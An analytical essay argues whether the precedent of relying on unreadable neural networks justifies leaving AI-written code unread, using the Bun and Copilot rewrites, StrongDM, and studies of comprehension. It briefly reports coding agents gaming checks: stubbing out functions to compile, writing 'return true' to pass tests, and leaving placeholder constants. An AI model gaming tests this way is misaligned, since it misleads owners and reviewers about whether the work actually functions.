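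Novikov and colleagues chose the rule by running candidates in a simulator on records of past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, the standard protection against overfitting. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

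Google could have used reinforcement learning to train a network for the same task. Novikov and colleagues say it preferred the written rule because the rule performed better and engineers could more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. A mistake in the rule would do limited harm, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found can run the job.

An automatic search can therefore produce legible code, at least when the result is short. AlphaEvolve's users can also have another language model grade each candidate for simplicity and add the grade to its score. But engineers can't tell from reading the rule why these four terms recover more capacity than the old rule did. That depends on Google's mix of jobs, and if the mix changes, they will have to measure again to learn whether the rule is still the best one.

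### The Bun and Copilot rewrites

Bun is a widely used program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig and grew tired of fixing crashes caused by mistakes in handling memory. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the busiest times. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs him, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. He also describes in detail what went wrong.

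The work went through four stages.

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide, which he read.
2. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning. A fourth copy applied the corrections.
3. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler.
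4. They then fixed failures until Bun's whole test suite passed on every platform. On Linux this meant more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million separate checks. They did not skip or delete any tests.

Sumner's approach to mistakes sounds like Chollet's account of training. He preferred to fix the process that generated the code rather than edit the code by hand, much as engineers do when they change a network's reward. At one point the agents made files compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to explain such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

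But Sumner treated the code as something he could read, unlike weights. He read a lot of it beside the original and could explain the regressions in the new version. All 19 known regressions have since been fixed. In one, Bun's development server stopped updating some web pages correctly. The Zig code had used a check called `assert`, and Zig always runs the code inside such a check. The agents had translated it as `debug_assert!`, which looks nearly the same, but Rust removes the whole check from the version that users receive, including, in this case, a step that the server needed.

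Sumner attributes most of the regressions to code like this, which looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently. This explanation is more useful than a single repair because it lets a programmer search the whole codebase for every other `debug_assert!` and check whether it contains a necessary step. After correcting one negative flip in a network, an engineer has no way to look up the others with the same cause.

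Another regression reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. An agent had written 64 where the original had 2,048, and had labeled it in a comment as a "stand-in" until a later stage of the work. Anybody who read that line would have known it was unfinished, but it got past the AI reviewers and the tests.

The rewritten program is in wide use. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code in June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. Sumner says the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version.

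GitHub's rewrite of the Copilot runtime, the program that manages a coding agent's sessions, tools and calls to a language model, was larger and took longer. Stephen Toub led its conversion into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to the summary of Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that the work took 14.5 weeks and about $120,000 worth of AI use, and that Toub's teammates reviewed it but no human read all of the code.

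InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old program in 128 batches of changes while continuing to release new versions. If the batches contained the whole program, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. That is a lot to review at once, but the team could stop and test after each batch.

### Code that owners leave unread on purpose

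In both rewrites, people read some of the code. Other developers decide beforehand not to read any. One speaker at a 2026 conference described building a system for storing files that had reached 350,000 lines of Rust, a language he had only "half learned" (transcript in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*). He lacked the skill to review the code himself, but he could have hired somebody who had it.

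Software developer Aaron Stannard's post *Software 2.0*, which takes its title from Karpathy, describes a security-critical program whose code Stannard doesn't read. The program analyses shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, and can run through thousands of test cases in under a minute. Stannard accepts that no set of tests could cover every possible command, and aims only to recognise the patterns that his software should allow. This is reasonable as long as the software refuses everything else, but the program could mistake a harmful command for a permitted one. An attacker can search for such a command outside the tested cases, and reading the code is one way its owner might find the mistake first.

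Armin Ronacher, who created Flask, a popular Python tool for building websites, went further and left agents unsupervised for a weekend. He asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a version of Python with a new way of running many tasks at once and different rules about where in a program a name is valid. The model could organise the work itself, keep notes and start other agents. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) reports that after 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

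Ronacher then studied the code the agents had written. One agent needed to change several of Python's source files. Instead of using its editing tool, it wrote a throwaway script that searched each file for certain pieces of text and inserted new code beside them, with several operations crammed onto each line. He had seen similar habits from the same model in ordinary programming work. He suspects that the model's training strongly rewards finishing long tasks and does little to discourage bad code. If so, the odd code comes from a fault in the model's weights, which people can't read as they can the code.

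Ronacher's experiment was a single run with one model on a very ambitious task. Bun's agents had a finished program to copy, a guide to follow and over a million checks to pass, whereas Ronacher's had to invent something new and plan the work themselves. The contrast suggests that a clear goal and some supervision matter more than how many lines the agents write. Being able to read the code was also of limited use to Ronacher. He could see what was wrong with it, but he says he learned nothing from the experiment about how to run a better one.

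### What it would cost to read everything

SmartBear, which sells code review tools, advises reviewers to read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, based partly on a study at Cisco. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year to review each of the two rewrites.

| Program | Lines | Hours of reading | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original Zig version | 535,496 | 1,785 | 45 |
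| Bun, Rust version | about 780,000 | 2,600 | 65 |
| Copilot runtime, Rust version | over 800,000 | over 2,660 | about 67 |

Few people could review code carefully for 40 hours a week, so the real time would be longer. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, reading the Rust version of Bun would cost $260,000. Sumner says the AI use that produced it cost about $165,000. Reading code used to cost less than writing it. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* notes that review kept up with writing only because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior one could write. At their fastest, Bun's agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and reading at that speed would have taken 260 people.

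These sums are large, but many companies could pay them. Five people working full time could have read the whole Copilot rewrite in the 14.5 weeks it took to produce. People can therefore read both programs in a way that they can't read a large network.

Maintainers also rarely need to read a whole program. Rust programmers have to write the word `unsafe` around code whose use of memory the compiler can't fully check. Bun has about 27,000 lines of such code. An engineer worried about memory errors can search for the word and start with those lines, which would take about 90 hours to read, compared with 2,600 for the whole program. The engineer would also have to read any nearby code those lines depend on.

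The estimates assume that AI-written code is as easy to read as other code, and it may not be. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer who works mostly in Python reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 commonly wrote two or three times as much code as necessary. A program three times longer than necessary takes about three times as long to read. The names looked sensible at first glance, but some functions took 10 to 20 inputs, and some files grew past 10,000 lines. In one session the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the programmer then needed four hours to get it to shorten and simplify them. The models could do better when the programmer pressed them, so part of the problem may be what people ask for.

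### Reading and understanding

A person could read all 780,000 lines of Bun and still not know how to change it well. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why in a 1985 paper, *Programming as Theory Building*. He thought the main product of programming was a "theory" of the program in the programmers' minds, rather than the program itself. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how to fit a new requirement into the existing design. Naur held that no text could fully pass on the theory.

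One of his examples was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the full source code, extensive documentation and personal advice to help it extend the compiler to a slightly different language. The second group often proposed additions that would have spoiled the design, and the original group immediately saw how to do the same thing simply within it. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without that advice, its original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

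On Naur's view, the Bun rewrite was less risky than its size suggests, because Sumner and his team already had a theory of the Zig version and he asked for a translation that kept the same structure. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code. But no person ever had a theory of how the conference speaker's 350,000 lines of Rust work.

The agents that wrote the code might have had a theory of it, in Naur's sense. An agent that has spent hours on a program can often say why a part is the way it is and use that knowledge to make the next change. It normally loses this knowledge when the session ends, apart from any notes it leaves, and Naur would not have expected notes to be enough. But he was probably too pessimistic about rebuilding a theory from text. Programmers can take over abandoned programs, though, as Naur said, it is slow and frustrating. An agent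 reads far faster than they do, so starting afresh each time is more practical for it. It is hard to tell whether the agent recovers the original reasons or invents plausible new ones, especially if no person ever knew the original ones.

Engineers can have a good theory of a network's data, rewards and architecture, but nobody has a good theory of its weights. Unread AI-written code is easier to understand later, because it comes in named parts that a person or agent can study one at a time. The longer people leave it unread, the more parts there are to study.

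### Coding agents as compilers

Some programmers think the worry about unread code will pass. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers colleagues who checked the assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) that their tools produced, until they learned to trust the tools. He expects teams to write specifications and enforce tests, and to leave the code unread as they now do with assembly code. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, likewise treats agents as a new layer on top of programming languages, and compares the resistance to them with the mistrust of earlier layers.

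Programmers can maintain software without reading its assembly code because the source code already determines what the program does. A compiler has to preserve that behavior, except in a few cases that the language's rules leave open. A request in English leaves far more undecided. For example, "Sound an alarm below 2.5 degrees" does not specify what should happen if the thermometer breaks and sends no reading. The agent has to choose, and its choice may be recorded only in the code. If the alarm then stays silent, the grower can't learn why from the request.

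A compiler also treats the same pattern the same way every time, whereas an agent may translate it correctly in one file and wrongly in the next. If a compiler has a bug, thousands of other users may have already run into it, and the developers can fix it once for everybody. The Bun rewrite is about as close as agents have come to doing a compiler's job, since they started from a complete program with an exact meaning, and they still introduced at least 19 regressions. Dash's own plan calls for human tests with "a named, accountable party", a precaution programmers don't take every time they run a compiler.

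Software libraries are another precedent for using unread code. James Randall points out in *Someone still has to sign it* that an ordinary application already contains tens of thousands of lines that its owner has never read, in libraries that other people wrote. But most of those libraries had human authors who understood them at the time, and other users help to find their faults. Code that an agent writes for one company may have neither advantage.

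### Generating the code again

If an agent can produce a program from a specification and tests, the program's owner could keep the specification and tests and treat the program as disposable. To change it, the owner would edit the specification and have an agent write the code again. Doug Turnbull, who teaches courses on search software, describes tests as the real source code and the program as a binary that agents compile from them. On this view, when an agent gets something wrong, the owner has left out a test.

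Naur would have agreed with part of this. He advised organisations that had lost the theory of a program to discard its text and have a new team solve the problem from scratch, because a theory built to fit someone else's old code might be worse and would probably cost more. Starting again was often too expensive in 1985, but it now costs very little for small programs. In *Coding agents are the new software*, S. Anand describes having Claude make a visual map of some blog posts, then use that work as background for a similar map of something else, without building a reusable tool. But he keeps the code that sorts his expense receipts and has an agent update it when a new kind of receipt turns up.

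Keeping the code is usually wiser once other people depend on it. Two programs that pass the same tests can differ in everything the tests leave out, just as two equally accurate networks can, and users come to rely on those details. For instance, the old version of Bun ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files. The new version crashed on such files, and no test caught it. The team fixed this with a small change to one line. Regenerating Bun from its tests would risk losing every such detail that the team had not yet written down, and each new version could lose different ones.

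Turnbull's answer would be to add a test for each failure. This works, and programmers have long done it for hand-written code. Regeneration becomes safer as the tests accumulate, and it is safest when it replaces a single component with a clear boundary and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. But a set of tests that fully describes a large program is itself a large program. Somebody has to correct it when requirements change, and notice when two tests conflict or when one checks for the wrong behaviour. Sumner's team had built up Bun's tests over years of fixing problems. An owner whose agents write both the code and the tests would have to read at least the tests to know what the agents were working towards, and Bun has more than 60,000 tests.

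## What the precedent of neural networks justifies

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's computer systems. Its AI team, which three engineers started in July 2025, does not allow people to write or review its code. Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, published these rules in February 2026. According to StrongDM's *Techniques*, the team treats its code like the weights of a neural network and judges whether the code is correct only by how it behaves.

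The team is relying on a precedent. Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Institutions already rely on neural networks that nobody can read.
2. That reliance has been justified.
3. Unread AI-written code is no harder to understand or control than a network.
4. So reliance on unread AI-written code is justified too.

### How far institutions rely on networks

Institutions use unreadable networks in serious work. Massachusetts General Hospital runs all 50,000 of its yearly screening mammograms through one and gives the radiologist the result, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

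Institutions have held back from using neural networks in other serious work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* draws on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individual people, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple regression formulas of a decades-old design, applied to a few hand-picked facts. More complex methods were rare. Practice may have changed since, but these institutions mostly didn't rely on anything unreadable, so they can't serve as a precedent for doing so.

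### Adopted or justified

Karpathy expected networks to spread where repeated testing was "possible and cheap". If he was right, the jobs networks now do are not a fair sample of the jobs someone might give to a program that no one has read.

Suppose 100 organisations consider using a neural network. For 40 of them, mistakes would be minor and easy to spot, and 38 of these go ahead. For the other 60, mistakes would be serious or hard to notice, and only 2 go ahead. If 36 of the 40 networks in use turn out well, the success rate is 90%, but both networks from the second group could be among the four failures. A company that wants to leave its access-control code unread would therefore learn very little from the 90% rate.

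The good record is also partly due to the fallbacks around the network. When the mammogram network misses a tumour and the radiologist spots it, the patient still gets the right treatment. Without the radiologist, the same network would have a worse record. Aviation, medicine and weather forecasting all kept such fallbacks.

Some failures are never recorded because nobody notices them, and others come to light only in use. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the facts the tool had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay. This gave away the answer in the tests, but in real use the tool was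 supposed to warn doctors before they knew a patient had sepsis. A network trained on the same records could make the same mistake, and so could a program that a coding agent wrote to pass tests based on them.

FDA clearance, which lets hospitals buy a medical device, is also weak evidence that the device makes patients better off. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 machine-learning devices that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Only three studies measured outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The other devices may still work well, and one that measures the volume of a heart chamber may need only a comparison with careful measurements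 by hand.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

The best case for relying on unexplained systems comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They use these drugs because experience and trials show that they help.

London adds that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed it was false. When causes are this poorly understood, London would put careful testing ahead of explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

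One of London's examples is a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked people with asthma as safer than average. In the hospital records they were safer, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network had correctly learned who dies under normal care, and that deciding who needs intensive care is a different task. This is fair, but the example also supports his opponents. Someone had to look at how the model treated asthma to find the danger, because an accuracy test on the same records could not have revealed it.

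As conditions of his argument, London wants each system limited to the task it was tested on, compared with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and checked again as circumstances change. Few of the 1,357 devices have evidence of this kind. According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering it in stages, as drug makers do, with tests on past data before clearance, studies in working clinics around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes at several hospitals afterwards. A hospital could justify relying on a network by meeting London's conditions, but his argument is not evidence that most hospitals have done so.

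Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London. They point out that a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to act on its advice, and people are more likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque network in 95% and a readable model in 90%. If the doctors follow the network half the time and the readable model nine times in ten, regardless of who is right, they are right in 87.5% of cases with the network and 89% with the readable model. They argue that in such a case the preference for accuracy would be the lethal prejudice.

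How often the numbers come out this way is an open question, and Hatherley and colleagues don't reject opaque systems altogether. They also cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. Their objection depends on having a doctor between the program and the patient, so it has little force against a program that acts by itself. Such a program raises a different problem, because nobody is there to overrule it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the whole debate, finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical system that lacks an explanation.

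### When a readable model would do as well

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people often give up readability without gaining anything. She was mainly concerned with tables of meaningful facts, such as people's ages and numbers of past offences. For such data, she wrote, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones.

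Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. She compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. On records from one Florida county, the two were about equally accurate. Entering more facts also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

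COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin says people could probably interpret it if its owner didn't keep it secret. Its use therefore shows that courts will accept an opaque tool they don't need, but not that neural networks are unnecessary.

Her explanation for why simple models do so well is that limited data usually leaves many different models about equally accurate. The larger and more varied this collection is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She also found that readability can improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

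Later evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate, and another of real policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy. The network in *XNNTab* (2025), which was also designed to be interpretable, beat the standard readable models on nearly every dataset tested. Networks for tabular data have since become much stronger. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that one called TabPFN-2.5 substantially outperforms carefully tuned tree-based models, long the usual choice for this work.

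*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a method that predicts each case by averaging the known answers for similar past cases, and a person can see how much each past case counted. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.2% of that of the opaque network it was based on. But a network still determines which cases are similar, so a user can see which examples mattered but not why.

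Rudin's claim that simple models usually do as well as opaque ones on tabular data looks weaker than it did in 2018. She proposes that, for certain important decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. The weaker claim doesn't undermine this rule, because the rule applies only where a readable model does as well. She also suggests a milder rule that would make sellers report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

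Either rule is awkward for StrongDM. The owner of a network can at least say that it makes fewer mistakes than any readable program, as in Karpathy's choice between a 90% accurate model we understand and a 99% accurate one we don't. Someone who leaves code unread can't say this, because reading a program doesn't make it less accurate. Google had a similar choice for its data centres and preferred the rule its engineers could read. Leaving code unread saves time that a team could use to write better tests, but the team would have to show that those tests catch more faults than reading would. The precedent is therefore weaker because code is more readable than weights, which removes the main excuse for not reading it.

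### Small gaps in understanding that add up

In *Intellectual Debt*, Jonathan Zittrain accepts much of London's case. He writes that only "the consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He says that people who use an answer without finding out why it is right take on intellectual debt, which, like other debt, is often worth having. Aspirin carried this debt from 1897, when researchers discovered it, until 1995, when they explained how it works.

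He still sees dangers in it. Systems that nobody can explain may fail on unusual inputs, and research may drift from basic science towards answers without theories, which he considers the most profound problem. The danger most relevant to software arises when many such debts interact, as they do in medicine. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, or in 1,013 groups of two or more. For twenty drugs, the figures are 190 and more than a million. Even if each drug has passed its own trial, nobody can test every combination, so doctors discover many bad interactions only after patients have suffered them.

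Even very simple programs can interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest new copy of a textbook about flies cost over $1.7 million on Amazon. Seller A set its price at 99.83% of Seller B's, and Seller B set its price at 127.059% of Seller A's. Multiplying the two gives 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% each round. At that rate, a $50 book reaches $1.7 million in 44 rounds.

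Both sellers' pricing rules were easy to read, but neither seller would have found a mistake by reading only their own. Readable code therefore doesn't fully protect against this sort of debt. It does make diagnosis quick, since Eisen worked out both rules from the prices alone. If the sellers had used neural networks instead, he might have seen the prices climbing without learning what either network would do next.

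Zittrain proposes that society keep a "balance sheet" of the places where it relies on unexplained answers, with the hidden data and algorithms held where researchers could study them. Some cases also have a simpler remedy. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules added circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. This didn't require anyone to explain every trading program first. But people need to know where the dangerous connections are to put limits there, and Zittrain argues that such connections can form without anyone planning them.

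He gives examples but doesn't measure how fast the danger grows. Kelly and colleagues found that language models from competing companies share failures. This supports one part of his argument, because systems that each have a good record could still all fail at once.

### From one component to a whole codebase

Unread code is in most ways easier to understand than a neural network, since anyone can still read it. But it may be harder to control, depending on what it is allowed to do. A network that examines scans produces a score, and ordinary code determines what happens next, whereas a codebase can delete files, send messages and move money.

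In the grower's orchard, one line of code keeps the heaters below 2,000 watts no matter what the network does. If agents also write that line and nobody reads it, an agent could remove the limit while fixing something else. Owners could accept unreadable networks partly because they could read the code around them. A company that leaves its whole codebase unread gives up this protection, so the precedent of neural networks doesn't justify that choice.

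Evidence that a component works also stays valid longer when its task stays the same. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1897, so old trials still apply to it, but a codebase may change dozens of times a week. If agents make 50 changes a week and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the owner should expect two or three such faults a year. That may be acceptable for a photo album, but hardly for software that controls access to a company's payroll records.

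StrongDM tries to solve this with far more testing than most companies could once afford. Its agents had at first passed some tests by writing `return true`, which reports success without doing any work. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that the team then wrote detailed scenarios of how customers would use the software and hid them from the agents that wrote the code. The team built working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of these scenarios an hour. It then measured how often users would get what they needed.

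Hidden scenarios are a sensible protection, and they can be rerun after every change. But StrongDM uses AI to judge the results, and Stanford Law School objects that the judge may have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the code. It also notes that no industry standard sets a passing score. The scenarios leave a further gap for a security product, because they describe what customers do, and an attacker will look for a case that no customer would try.

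A program's job can also become more important without anybody deciding that it should. In *Which Code Is Allowed to Be Understood by Nobody*, Phoenix (2026) accepts leaving temporary code unread, such as a quick version of a product that will be thrown away if customers don't want it. He worries that customers sometimes do want it and start to depend on it. The code hasn't changed, so nothing prompts the team to go back and read it. He recommends listing every part of a system that is in regular use and asking which parts nobody has understood for six months. This is one engineer's advice, without measurements, but it addresses a weakness in the precedent, which comes from networks whose jobs stay the same, such as eye screening.

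The precedent does include software that is neither narrow nor fixed. Large language models do thousands of different jobs, their makers replace them every few months, and institutions rely on them anyway. But they are the newest part of the precedent and the part with the least evidence that the reliance was justified. OpenAI has had to withdraw one release and cancel another because of faults that came in with an update.

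### Whether the precedent lowered the bar

Some people could instead read the same history as a warning. Once organisations had accepted one component that nobody could read, they may have accepted the next more easily and on weaker evidence. StrongDM's comparison of its code to weights is consistent with this, though the team might have stopped reading code anyway and thought of the comparison afterwards.

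Medical devices are the clearest example of one approval leading to another. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a company can get a device cleared by showing it is "substantially equivalent" to one already cleared. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced these chains of clearances for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices went back to one that contained no AI, and in radiology the task often changed along the way. A program that displays scans might serve as the precedent for one that outlines the lungs, and that program for one that marks possible tumours, so that small steps lead to a program that does an entirely different job from the first.

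Only a few recalls might have involved the AI parts of these devices. This counts against the warning, although failures that nobody notices don't lead to recalls. The procedure also allowed this kind of drift before neural networks arrived, so accepting them can't have caused it.

*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) cites research in which people who received automatic recommendations accepted more wrong ones and missed more of the problems that the system had missed. But trusting a program in one task is different from lowering one's standards for another. A simpler explanation for unread code is that agents write it faster than people can read it, which would be true even if no hospital had ever used a neural network. Regulators in aviation and medicine have raised some standards by writing new requirements specifically for neural networks.

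Researchers could test whether accepting networks caused programmers to read less code by comparing similar teams. Suppose that after coding agents arrived, the share of code changes that teams read fell from 90% to 40% on teams that had run networks for years, and from 90% to 45% on teams without networks. Experience with networks would then explain at most about 5 points of the 50-point fall.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of engineers to read about a successful neural network that nobody understands and the other half to read an unrelated success story, then ask everyone whether to release the same unread program. If the first group approved the program more often or asked for fewer tests, the precedent would have lowered their standard. To study regulators, researchers could check whether they required less evidence for later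 devices in a chain than for earlier ones with the same risk. Until someone does studies like these, the warning is a plausible guess about cause and effect.

### What an owner can take from the precedent

The history of networks does justify relying on some programs that nobody has read, including programs that agents wrote. It supports an owner who can meet these conditions:

- The program has a stated job, and the owner can score its results against answers that don't come from the same kind of AI system.
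- The test cases resemble those in real use, and the owner repeats the tests whenever the program or its job changes.
- Failures become obvious quickly and do little damage, or an independent person or program catches them first.
- Code that somebody has read limits what the program can do.
- Reading the program would cost more than the mistakes it would probably prevent.

A program that converts a museum's old photographs to a new file format could meet all five. The museum can compare the new pictures with the originals, keep the originals, and prevent the program from changing anything else. The precedent doesn't justify leaving an access-control system's code unread, because all five are much harder to meet there. A wrongly granted permission may go unnoticed for months, attackers will search for cases outside the tests, and the program itself limits what other people and programs can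 do.

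## Whether AI-written code creates a new dependence

If a company's coding agents wrote its access-control system and nobody at the company has read the code, the company will most likely ask an agent to make any repairs. It then depends on agents to maintain its software as well as to write it. Owners of neural networks depend on different things that they also can't easily replace.

### What an owner can repair after losing something

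One way to measure an owner's dependence on something is to imagine taking it away, then ask which repairs the owner could still make and how long finding a replacement would take.

| What the owner loses | Code that people wrote and know | A trained network | AI-written code that nobody has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who built it | New programmers have to learn it by reading | New engineers can retrain it if they have the data and records | Agents can carry on, but may not know the reasons behind it |
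| The training data | No effect | Fine-tuning and patches still work; repairs that depend on the original examples don't | No effect |
| Computing power for training | No effect | Retraining stops; blocks and instructions still work | No effect, as long as the agent's supplier has enough |
| The tests | Repairs become riskier | Nobody can tell whether retraining worked | Nobody can tell whether a repair worked without reading the code |
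| Every coding agent | Repairs may take longer | Repairs may take longer | Repairs stop until people learn the code |

To retrain a network, its owner needs training data, training code, computing power, tests and staff who know how to use them. Losing any of these can stop retraining. But the owner can back up the data, rent computing power and hire new staff without the network's help.

Maintaining AI-written code that no one has read requires either people who understand it or an agent that can work it out. In one respect, this makes the code easier to maintain than a trained network. If a company's usual AI supplier goes out of business, the company can give the code to another supplier's agent the same day, whereas a network's owner who has lost the training data may be unable to replace it.

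The company is in serious trouble only if it loses every agent at once. An internet outage could cut off access to them for a few hours, and a customer's secrecy rules could bar them from one project. The loss would last longer if the company stopped trusting agents, for example after finding the same hidden fault in the work of several.

An agent that repairs a company's software reliably can also get worse without the company noticing. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software-engineering (SE) agents. Interviewees had seen an agent's behaviour change because the supplier updated the underlying model, even though their own code, prompts and tools had stayed the same.

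### How well people know the code they generate

If the agents did disappear, people would have to take over the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers knew code they had recently produced. Each participant solved one small programming task alone and another with the help of a language model. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in both of the participant's programs and in a finished solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for errors.

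| | Own code | Code generated with the model | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants searched their own code 20% faster than the generated code and found 11% more errors in it, about 3.5 of the four planted in each program compared with 3.2. Using the model saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search. That tradeoff is worthwhile unless a missed error would do serious harm.

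They also did much better with generated code than with unfamiliar code, so prompting the model and fitting its answer into a program had taught them something. How much they learned depended on how they used the model. Participants who copied more of their program from the model and more of their prompts from the task description took longer to find each error.

Each task required only a single Java method (a short, named piece of a program), so the experiment can't show what happens in a program of 100,000 lines. The model was Qwen3-32B, an older and fairly small open-weight model, and the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode for faster answers. When they gave it only the description of one task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants who used it for that task probably had to study the code to get it working. A current coding agent would probably solve all three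 tasks right away, leaving people less reason to look at the code.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn a new tool while a model helps them use it. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once that none of them had used before. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a company would need most if it lost its AI agents.

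The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions. How people used the model seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to find or check errors averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts might have done well anyway.

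*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the removal test. In it, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own programs. Next, they had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone could use the limited chatbot for this, but not the agent.

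The students with the agent had finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their programs much less. They still extended their programs about as well as the other students did, because the programs worked better to begin with, which made up for the weaker understanding. When the researchers accounted for the quality of the first program, the comparison favored the students who had written their own. A small game may also be too easy a test, since making a few additions rarely requires knowing the whole design.

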